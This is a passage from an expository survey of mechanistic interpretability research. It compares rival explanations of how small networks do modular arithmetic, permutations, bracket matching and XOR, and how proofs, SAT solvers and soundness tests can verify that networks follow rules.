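The scores therefore contain evidence about the procedure even when every answer is right. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, both trained to add modulo 59. In the fixed-attention network, the right answer's score depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza procedure predicts. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula can fit fairly well even when it describes the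 wrong procedure.

The frequency tests alone couldn't have distinguished the two procedures either, because a Pizza network also builds its scores from a few frequencies, and removing those would damage it too.

The Clock has to multiply values that depend on different inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which two ordinary hidden units can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of learned attention and a fixed pattern, and found a fairly sharp switch between the two procedures. Networks with more learned attention tended to use the Clock, and those with wider layers tended to use the Pizza.

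Many networks used neither procedure in a recognisable form. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy in these experiments, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four layers arranged the numbers in clear circles. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing the procedures those networks used to later work.

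### When two readings describe the same thing

Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on how much detail a description includes. Both turn numbers into angles and find the angle of the sum, but they use different arithmetic. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the rival accounts. Such a description could be correct and still leave out the weakness for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which follows only from the more detailed Pizza account.

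A procedure can also look complicated because the reader has chosen the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested that their method was harder to read than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how the networks were analysed. If each number is written as a power of a suitable base, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are indexed by exponent, the network uses only a few frequencies, as in addition, and it adds the exponents on a circle.

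*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports rotation in a network that generates an image of the answer, with the same trigonometric identities as in transformers that output a number.

### The dispute over permutations

Researchers next looked for one method behind many tasks. A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items, and applying two in a row gives another permutation. Five items have 120 permutations, so the table of all ordered pairs has 14,400 entries. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains on 40% of this table, so the test contains new pairs but no new permutations.

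Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this task with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation a so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations. The network would score each possible answer c by

trace of ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ, so this score is just twice the Clock's.

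In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the hidden units check simple facts about where items go. For example, a unit might check whether doing b and then a moves the item in place 5 to place 1. Suppose b moves that item to place i, and a moves the item in place j to place 1. Then the item from place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when i = j. One part of the unit's input contributes 2i − 6 and the other 6 − 2j, so the total is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when i = j.

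The unit outputs its total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so it misses the cases where i is smaller than j. A second unit with the signs reversed catches these. If either unit fires, b followed by a doesn't move the item from place 5 to place 1, and the network can rule out every answer that does. There are 25 such pairs of places, and checking all of them leaves only the right permutation. Nothing in this process multiplies matrices. (The set of all permutations that move the item in place 5 to place 1 is an example of a coset.)

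The two accounts are easy to confuse because they can predict the same scores. In the simplest case, ρ(a) is a grid of 0s and 1s that shows where each item goes. The trace in the formula then equals the number of places where the combined permutation and c agree. A network that counts these agreements will therefore produce scores that match the trace, whether or not it computes a matrix product. Stander and colleagues say most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits both accounts, and say they couldn't reproduce the rest.

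To separate the accounts, Stander and colleagues changed 128 trained networks in ways for which the coset account makes definite predictions:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of one permutation's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace max(0, x) with the absolute value of x | 100% |

Reversing both signs leaves every zero total at zero, but reversing only one stops the terms from cancelling. The last change, using an absolute value, provides the strongest evidence. It lets a single unit detect a mismatch in either direction, so the coset account predicts an improvement. The average loss did fall, from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

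The dispute continued with *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), which argues that both accounts left much of the internal structure unexplained and offers one that combines them. The combined account fits a large share of the networks the paper examines, but many others don't follow it. Testing a prediction on which two accounts differ can rule out one of them, but it can't show that the other is complete.

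### Counting the readings of a small network

Networks A and B compute XOR by different steps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a single XOR network allows. Their network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

They tried two common approaches. The first looks for a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, then assigns a logic gate to each remaining unit. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent sets of gates each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

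For example, suppose a unit outputs x₁ + x₂, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows. The unit is an OR gate if a reader counts both 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 counts as "true". Either reading is acceptable if the later units can be read as gates consistent with it.

The second approach starts with a proposed program and looks for its intermediate values in the network. It tests the program by swapping internal values between inputs. In network A, for example, h₁ should mean "at least one input is on". Suppose we run the network on 0, 0 but replace h₁ with its value from 0, 1. In the program, "at least one" is now true and "both" is false, so the output should be 1, and it is. An explanation passes if every swap has the predicted effect. Méloux and colleagues tried only two programs on their XOR network. Both passed, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

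As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% did under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't solve the problem.

These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations because they count the same program at two locations twice. It matters more that two different programs passed every swap in the same network. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the choice to one either.

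### Useful without being unique

One reply to Méloux and colleagues' result, which they discuss themselves, is that an explanation needn't be unique if it serves its purpose. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. Similarly, if two readings of a network both predict its outputs and how it will respond to changes, an engineer can use either.

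This reply works as long as the readings agree on the cases that matter for the purpose. The matrix and coset accounts both explained the permutation networks' scores, but only one correctly predicted the effect of introducing an absolute value, so an engineer planning that change would have needed that account.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every internal state and justify whatever it leaves out. They note that large language models may not have the same problem, but say someone would have to show why it disappears.

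### Testing whether two networks work alike

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing an explanation for either.

They first make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether each network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. If the two networks work alike, their own variant should be closer only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes two such comparisons. If s is the number of times that the network's own variant is closer, the score is

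1 − |s/n − 1|

This is 1 if the own variant wins half of the comparisons and 0 if it wins all of them.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on hand-built transformers, where they knew the answer. Each transformer decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of the six designs sort the list first, and the other two count. They made 100 variants of each design. Scores were high between networks with the same design, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs and only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs.

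They then applied it to two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.73 for pairs of models within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 for pairs from different families, though two of the mixed pairs scored unexpectedly high.

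If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply their explanation of it to a larger one. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network don't matter for the task. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had identified, and Méloux and colleagues had shown that such circuits may not be unique.

### Brackets that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's internal behaviour on familiar inputs reveals which rule it will apply to unfamiliar ones.

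Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets. The training data fitted both a counting rule and a nesting rule. Under the counting rule, a string is correct if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
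|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | correct | correct | training |
| `()))` | incorrect | incorrect | training |
| `())(` | correct | incorrect | test only |

The transformers had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the random starting weights, the order of the examples and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the two types used in training.

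On strings of the third type, the transformers' answers formed three clusters. One cluster followed the counting rule, and 66 transformers did so on every test string. Another mostly followed the nesting rule, though only three transformers did so without exception. The third contained 18 transformers that based their answers only on the first bracket and accepted any string that began with an opening one. Many of the remaining transformers, especially those with three layers, fell between the two intended rules.

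The first-bracket cluster is the strangest. Its shortcut would be right on only about 75% of the training strings, so these transformers must have used a better method on those strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the transformers learned the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar strings, but that it still determines their answers on unfamiliar ones. All 18 of these transformers had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which fits the suggestion, because weight decay tends to remove unused parts.

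### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues then looked at where each attention head attended when the transformer reached the end of a familiar string. At some positions (only the third in `())(`), the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. Some heads gave these positions more attention than all others, and some gave them less. Li and colleagues counted a head as hierarchical if it separated the positions in this way on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

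The one-layer transformers had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 transformers with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. The method missed about a third of the transformers that rejected most of the test strings.

A transformer's attention heads were a weaker predictor of whether it belonged to the nesting cluster than its training settings were. Given one transformer from the cluster and one from outside it, predictions from the heads were right 85% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 95% for predictions from depth, width and weight decay. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, predictions from the heads were right 73% of the time, while those from the training settings were right 54% of the time, barely better than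 chance.

To see whether the heads produced the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues made every head attend evenly to all earlier positions. They sorted the heads by what they did on the test strings:

- Violation-detecting heads attend to the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. Transformers with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the change.
- Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and to the other positions otherwise. Transformers with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the change.

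Sign-matching heads indicate that a transformer follows the nesting rule, yet they work against that rule. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern.

However, a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to detecting violations on the test strings. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by what they did on familiar strings, the same change tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The reversal is therefore clear only for heads identified on the test strings, but the original aim was to predict behaviour without using those strings.

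### Whether a causal explanation also predicts

The bracket experiment shows that an intervention's result may hold only for the inputs used, although researchers often treat interventions as the best test of an explanation. Spreading attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which suggests that the attention patterns hardly matter. The same change had large effects on the test strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated across transformers (0.24, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

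One possible reason is that a network has backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs but fail on others. A part can then seem unnecessary when the network is tested on familiar inputs, yet still determine its output on unfamiliar ones.

A second experiment found a milder separation between what predicts a network's behaviour and what causes it. Li and colleagues examined 79 transformers that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a transformer that has learned the grammar moves "does" to the front. One that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The presence of heads that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences again predicted that a transformer would follow the grammatical rule, but removing those heads' attention patterns had almost no effect.

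Causal tests can still be useful for prediction. Li and colleagues cite a study in which causal features predicted a model's errors on new inputs better than other features did. Their own method requires knowing both candidate rules in advance and having many similar transformers to compare. These are rarely available, and someone examining a single large model may have neither.

### Programs or collections of heuristics

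Researchers who study network internals often hypothesise that deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples. Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal version in the 1960s, in which every program that fits the data is weighted by its length. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, but these researchers suggest that gradient descent reaches similar results by finding compact procedures built from reusable parts.

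The modular addition network is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis. It was trained only on questions and answers, yet it found a general method. It had already fitted its training pairs by memorising them, so something other than accuracy must have favoured the rotation procedure. Nanda and colleagues point to weight decay, since rotation needs smaller weights than memorising. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. The hypothesis also fits the short RASP programs that other researchers have extracted from transformers, and an image classifier studied by Chris Olah and colleagues, in which a car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies.

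By contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many partial heuristics. For example, a model adding 47 and 38 might use one heuristic that favours answers between 80 and 90, because of the rough size of the numbers, and another that favours answers ending in 5, because the last digits are 7 and 8. Only 85 satisfies both. Neither heuristic adds the numbers, and a collection of such heuristics may not work for longer numbers.

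Any network is trivially a program, including one that uses a collection of heuristics. The disagreement is about whether the program is short and whether it works beyond the training examples. The evidence on each side comes from very different networks. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on a single task, with a strong penalty on large weights, for 40,000 passes through the data. A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, so its training may be less likely to replace heuristics that usually work.

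It is hard to say what "short" means for a network, because weight decay favoured counting in the bracket transformers with one or three layers and nesting in those with two. If training always favoured the simplest rule, weight decay should have pushed them all towards the same one. The length of a program similarly depends on the programming language. A transformer's architecture corresponds to the language, so a rule that is short for one network can be long for another.

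A network can also be a mix of the two. The 18 transformers that judged unfamiliar strings by their first bracket also had a method that was at least 99% accurate on familiar ones. A reader who extracted only that method could have explained every test on familiar strings well, but would have wrongly predicted the networks' answers for many unfamiliar ones.

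## Proving that a network follows a rule on every input

A proof covers every input in a stated domain, so it guards against surprises like the first-bracket shortcut. The simplest proof is to run the network on all of those inputs and check each output.

### Checking every input

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked every possible input to small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and checking them all takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. The 151 transformers had an average accuracy of 99.92%, or about 13,000 wrong answers each. A complete check can therefore also show that a network breaks the rule on some inputs.

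Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, so checking every input was feasible only for lists of up to four numbers. For ten-digit addition, checking all 10²⁰ pairs would take over 3,000 years at a billion sums per second. A rule that covers inputs of any length has infinitely many cases, so they can't all be checked one by one.

### Searching for a mistake with a SAT solver

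If every value inside a network is 0 or 1, a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver can check the network against a rule without trying each input individually. The solver takes a logical formula and searches for values that make it true. Here, the formula describes both the network and the rule, and requires their outputs to differ. Any solution gives an input on which the network breaks the rule. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network follows the rule on every input.

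Solvers usually work with a list of short conditions that must all hold. For the gate h = a AND b, the conditions are:

- a, or not h
- b, or not h
- h, or not a, or not b

Once the solver tries h = 1, the first two conditions force a and b to be 1, which eliminates many inputs at once. If the solver compared Rule 150 with network A with a third input, it would return 111, the only neighbourhood where they differ.

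Threshold units are harder to write this way. A binarized network has weights and unit outputs of −1 or 1, so a unit turns on when enough of its inputs match the signs of its weights. To state directly that at least 51 of 100 inputs match, we would have to say that every group of 50 contains a match, and there are about 10²⁹ such groups. Practical encodings instead add variables that count the matches. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) introduced what they describe as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network, and used it on medium-sized image classifiers. According to *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), the formula for even a few hundred neurons can have millions of variables and conditions. Formulas that large are very difficult for current solvers.

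Logic gate networks are easier to encode because each node is already a two-input gate. In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a SAT encoding of these networks on five datasets, verifying fairness and robustness (small changes to an input don't change the answer). These properties are weaker than following a complete rule, but for most real data nobody can write down a complete rule to compare with.

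### Rules about graphs

Some rules apply to graphs of any size, so neither method can cover every input. A knowledge graph stores facts as properties of nodes ("Ana is a student") and as labelled edges between them ("Ben advises Ana"). A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, which starts as 1s and 0s for the node's known properties. Each layer then computes a new list for every node:

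new values = σ(b + A · own values + Σ B_c · sum of the neighbours' values)

Σ adds up the contributions from each edge type c. A and B_c are tables of learned weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a function such as max(0, x). After the last layer, every number that reaches a threshold becomes a predicted property. The network uses the same weights at every node, so it can process a graph of any size.

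Datalog is a language for if-then rules with variables, such as "if X advises Y and Y is a student, then X is a teacher". The rules ∂ILP learned for "before" have this form. Basic Datalog has no "not", so a rule cannot require a fact to be absent.

Two properties relate such a rule to a network:

- A rule is sound if the network also draws every conclusion that the rule draws, on every possible graph.
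- A rule is complete if it draws every conclusion that the network draws, on every possible graph.

A rule with both properties is equivalent to the network. Neither property says whether the conclusions are true.

Suppose a network labels a node "true" when

0.9 × (number of A-neighbours) − 0.2 × (number of B-neighbours) ≥ 0.5

One A-neighbour seems to be enough, which suggests the rule "if X has an A-neighbour, then X is true":

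| A-neighbours | B-neighbours | Score | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | true | true |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | true | true |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | not true | true |
| 2 | 7 | 0.4 | not true | true |
| 0 | any number | 0 or less | not true | not true |

The third row shows that the rule is unsound. If we change the rule to require two A-neighbours, an input with seven B-neighbours is a counterexample. No Datalog rule with this conclusion can be sound, because we can always add more B-neighbours and a Datalog rule cannot forbid them. The original rule is complete, because the score can't reach 0.5 without an A-neighbour.

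### Trained networks with no sound rules

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a test for trained networks. The test checks for a type of node that lowers the target's score when connected to it by a chain of edges. If one exists, attaching enough copies brings the score below the threshold, whatever else the graph contains. Finding one such type disproves every Datalog rule with the conclusion being scored.

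They applied the test to R-GCN, a popular type of graph network, using a version that adds up the neighbours' values. To make rules easy to learn, they took two existing knowledge graphs, one about words and one about general facts, and added all the conclusions of some simple rules, such as rules of the form "if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y)". The networks then had to predict missing facts.

None of the ordinary trained networks had a single sound rule, even those with an average accuracy of 99.66% on data where most of the correct answers followed from the simple pattern above.

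This is a very strict standard. A rule that fails only when a node has 10,000 neighbours is just as unsound as one that fails with three, and the proof allows any number of extra nodes, even more than would occur in real data. The networks may well have followed the intended rules on every realistic graph, but there is no guarantee that they do so on all graphs.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks in which they set every negative weight to zero after each update. Adding facts to a graph then never lowers a score, so it is enough to check a rule on the smallest graphs that meet its conditions. If the network derives the rule's conclusion on those graphs, it also derives it on any graph made by adding facts to them. In the example above, replacing −0.2 with 0 makes the A-neighbour rule sound.

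| Rules used to generate the data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Rules without "not" that became sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Words: if R(X, Y), then R(Y, X) | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| General facts: if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y) | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| Words: the first pattern, plus rules with "not" | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
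| Words: a longer pattern, plus rules with "not" | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |

The restriction barely reduced performance when the data didn't involve "not", but reduced it by more than 20 percentage points when it did. On three standard benchmarks, accuracy rose, in one case from 60.4% to 91.9%. Morris and colleagues attribute the increase to a shortage of useful validation examples for setting the ordinary networks' thresholds, so it isn't good evidence that negative weights were harmful.

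They also tried a compromise, removing only the smallest weights until more than half of the outputs could no longer fall when facts were added. On the fourth dataset in the table, accuracy was then 69.6% and 30% of the rules were sound. This was a poor tradeoff because most of the accuracy had already been lost.

### Averages and absurd rules

Many graph networks average the values of a node's neighbours instead of adding them. Morris and Horrocks (2025) studied such networks without negative weights in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*. Even without negative weights, extra neighbours can stop a rule from holding because they can lower the average. For example, a network might label a node "true" if at least half of its neighbours have property A. One neighbour with A is enough on its own, but not alongside two neighbours without it. First-order logic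 can express any single Datalog rule and much more, but it can't define "at least half", so no set of first-order rules is equivalent to this network.

Morris and Horrocks prove that very few rules can be sound for these networks. They show that, in a broad class of rules without "not", every sound rule follows from simpler sound rules. These simpler rules mention only a node's own properties and whether it has any edge of a given type, not its neighbours' properties.

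The proof works by diluting the effect of property A. Suppose the rule "if X has a neighbour with A, then X is true" is sound. The rule still applies however many neighbours with no properties we add to X, so the network must still output "true". As we add them, its calculation approaches the one for a node whose only neighbour has no properties. The network must therefore output "true" for that node too, so A was never necessary.

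Checking each of the simpler rules takes only one run of the network, on a graph with two nodes. For the datasets about words, Morris and Horrocks covered all 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 rules, each of which combines any subset of 15 possible conditions with one of 11 possible conclusions.

Some of the rules that proved sound were absurd. On a dataset about universities, the networks averaged 91.5% accuracy, and one of their sound rules was that everything is a publication. Publications in this dataset have no incoming edges, so the network learned to apply the label when it receives no information from neighbours. Because it has no negative weights, receiving information can't remove the label, so the label applies to everything. Another sound rule was that a department that is also an undergraduate student and advises someone is a full professor. On a dataset of general facts, the networks had an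 average of 29 sound rules with no conditions.

On data generated by the rule "if R(X, Y), then R(Y, X)", by contrast, the averaging networks had 100% accuracy but almost no sound rules. The generating rule has a form that can't be sound for them. All the generating rules were sound for the adding networks without negative weights, so Morris and Horrocks suggest that adding may be preferable when someone needs provable soundness.

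For any single prediction by an averaging network, one can also write a sound rule that describes the node's surroundings in full, including the exact number of neighbours. These rules are long and come close to restating the example. On the university data, they had an average of 25 conditions. Using a simpler sound rule wherever one gave the same conclusion reduced the average to 11.

### Using recursion to cover every length

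In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) proved that trained networks handle inputs of every size. They used an existing design in which a recurrent network controls a simple machine. At each step, the network reads a few cells of a scratchpad and picks the next action, such as writing a digit, moving a pointer or calling a subprogram. Its training examples show every step of a correct calculation, not just the answer.

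For addition, the scratchpad holds the two numbers, the carries and the output. The recursive version works like this:

```
ADD
    ADD1     add the current column, write the digit and any carry
    LSHIFT   move every pointer one column to the left
    ADD      do the same for the remaining columns
```

The original version repeats ADD1 and LSHIFT in a loop, and the network's internal numbers carry over from column to column. After 500 columns, they could have values that never occurred in any test. In the recursive version, each call to a subprogram starts with these numbers at zero, so the network begins the 500th column in the same state as the first. One call to ADD takes a fixed number of steps and involves only finitely many possible combinations of digits and carries. If the network acts correctly on all of them, every call adds its own column correctly and leaves a correct, shorter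 problem for the next call. By induction, the network can then add numbers of any length.

To make this precise, Cai and colleagues define V as the set of all sequences of observations that can occur within one call. They prove that, for every sequence in V, the network picks the same next action as a correct reference program. In practice, they run the network on a set of problems that together produce everything in V:

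- Addition takes 20,181 problems, assuming that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros.
- Topological sorting, which orders the nodes of a graph so that every arrow points forwards, takes 73 graphs.
- Quicksort, a standard sorting method, takes a single list of ten numbers.

One list is enough to verify quicksort because the network never receives the numbers themselves. The machine compares them and gives the network only the result, along with a few facts about the pointers, so there are very few combinations to test.

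The trained networks passed all of these checks. Recursion also helped quicksort work on longer lists. Both versions trained on four lists of five numbers and sorted new lists of seven perfectly, but on lists of 20 the original version succeeded 30% of the time and the recursive one 100%. On addition, both versions solved every problem tried, up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive version has been proved correct.

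The proof assumes that the reference program is correct, that the machine performs its own operations correctly, and that V is complete, because a sequence missing from V might cause an error that the checks don't catch. It also requires a reset at each call and finite observations, which excludes tasks where the network reads images or speech. A finite check is enough only because the tester knows how the system works, as with test suites for finite-state machines.

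Even small design choices can make V hard to work out. An earlier version of quicksort did so because it needed more functions and observations, although it generalised just as well in tests. The training examples also come from a correct program, so the proof shows that a network has copied a known algorithm and doesn't help someone who has no algorithm to begin with.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

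Gross and colleagues wanted to avoid checking all 16.8 million inputs to their transformers, so they first worked out how the transformers find the largest number. The single attention head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number gets most of the attention unless others are close to it. The head then copies what it attends to.

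A proof can use the fact that attention produces an average. For example, if the transformer answers 50 for simpler lists such as [10, 10, 50, 30] and [20, 20, 50, 30], it must also answer 50 for [10, 20, 50, 30]. The proof therefore only needs to consider lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This reduces the work from the order of 64⁵ to the order of 64³.

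Even shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They treat groups of small numbers together and assume the worst about anything they don't calculate. Each proof gives a lower bound on the accuracy:

| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Grouping small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
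| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Every row uses the same transformers. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, but it gives no guarantee for nearly 800,000 inputs, most of which the transformers get right.

The last two rows differ in how they combine worst cases. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number y. The first part is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, and the second is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, so the sum is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses a different y for each. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the minimum.

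Knowing that this is safe requires some understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding led to better bounds. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number, and these tended to give higher bounds for transformers that came closer to satisfying the assumption. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to assess explanations that researchers obtained by other means, since an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof.

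The main obstacle is small errors that have no pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Replacing each matrix with a simpler one introduces only a small error, but a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors. In the network Gross and colleagues studied, which had just one attention layer and no feedforward layers, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem should get worse in deeper networks.

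### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to find circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its output when the rest of the network is held at fixed values. Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the network's output for all of the infinitely many images in a small region around each chosen image.

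The method gives the network and the circuit the same input and uses a verification program to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than the tolerance. It removes one component at a time and keeps each removal only if the program proves that the difference cannot exceed the tolerance.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time, sampling | Average time, proof |
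|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

By construction, all the circuits found by proof held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. The networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

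Their toy example with XOR shows that a provably faithful circuit needn't be the only one. It has six components, whose values are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, x₂ XOR x₂

The output is the XOR of all six components, which simplifies to x₂. The first three components alone give the right output on every input. Removing any one of them breaks this circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a single component that still works. The second and fourth components also form a faithful circuit, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and neither can be removed. Méloux and colleagues found many competing explanations of one small network, and in this example, too, more than one circuit can be proved faithful.

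These guarantees cover only how closely a circuit matches its network on inputs near the chosen images. If the network misclassifies a traffic sign, a faithful circuit will normally reproduce the mistake.

### Proofs about the network and proofs about a program

It is often easier to prove something about an extracted program than about the network it came from. But the result applies to the network only if there is also a proof connecting the two, and a high rate of matching outputs on a sample isn't enough.

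The rule "if X has an A-neighbour, then X is true" shows what can go wrong. We can easily prove two things about it:

- It never labels a node that has no A-neighbour.
- Adding B-neighbours never removes a label.

The network with weights of 0.9 and −0.2 has only the first property. It has this property because the rule is complete, so the network can't label any node that the rule doesn't. It would also have the second property if the rule were equivalent to the network, but the rule is unsound, because three B-neighbours are enough to remove a label.

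Real extraction methods have had this problem. Morris and colleagues point to earlier work on Neural-LP and DRUM, two neural systems designed to produce Datalog rules. The rules extracted from a trained model could derive facts the model didn't predict and miss facts it did. Other researchers later adapted both systems so that the extracted rules were sound and complete.

Cai and colleagues avoided the problem by running the trained network itself on every case in V. Another solution is to use the extracted program in place of the network. If a designer converts a logic gate network into a circuit and deploys the circuit, a SAT proof about the circuit applies to the system in use, even if the conversion changed some of the network's answers.

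A smaller problem is that computers round their results, so a network can behave differently on a computer than on paper. In the example, one A-neighbour and two B-neighbours give a score of exactly 0.5, so the label should be "true". In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.9 − 0.4 gives 0.5, but subtracting 0.2 twice gives a number slightly below 0.5, and the network no longer assigns the label. Gross and colleagues include a separate step in their proofs to account for rounding. The software that produces a proof can also contain errors. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* reports that, as of 2025, the usual frameworks for verifying neural networks had no fully verified proof checker.
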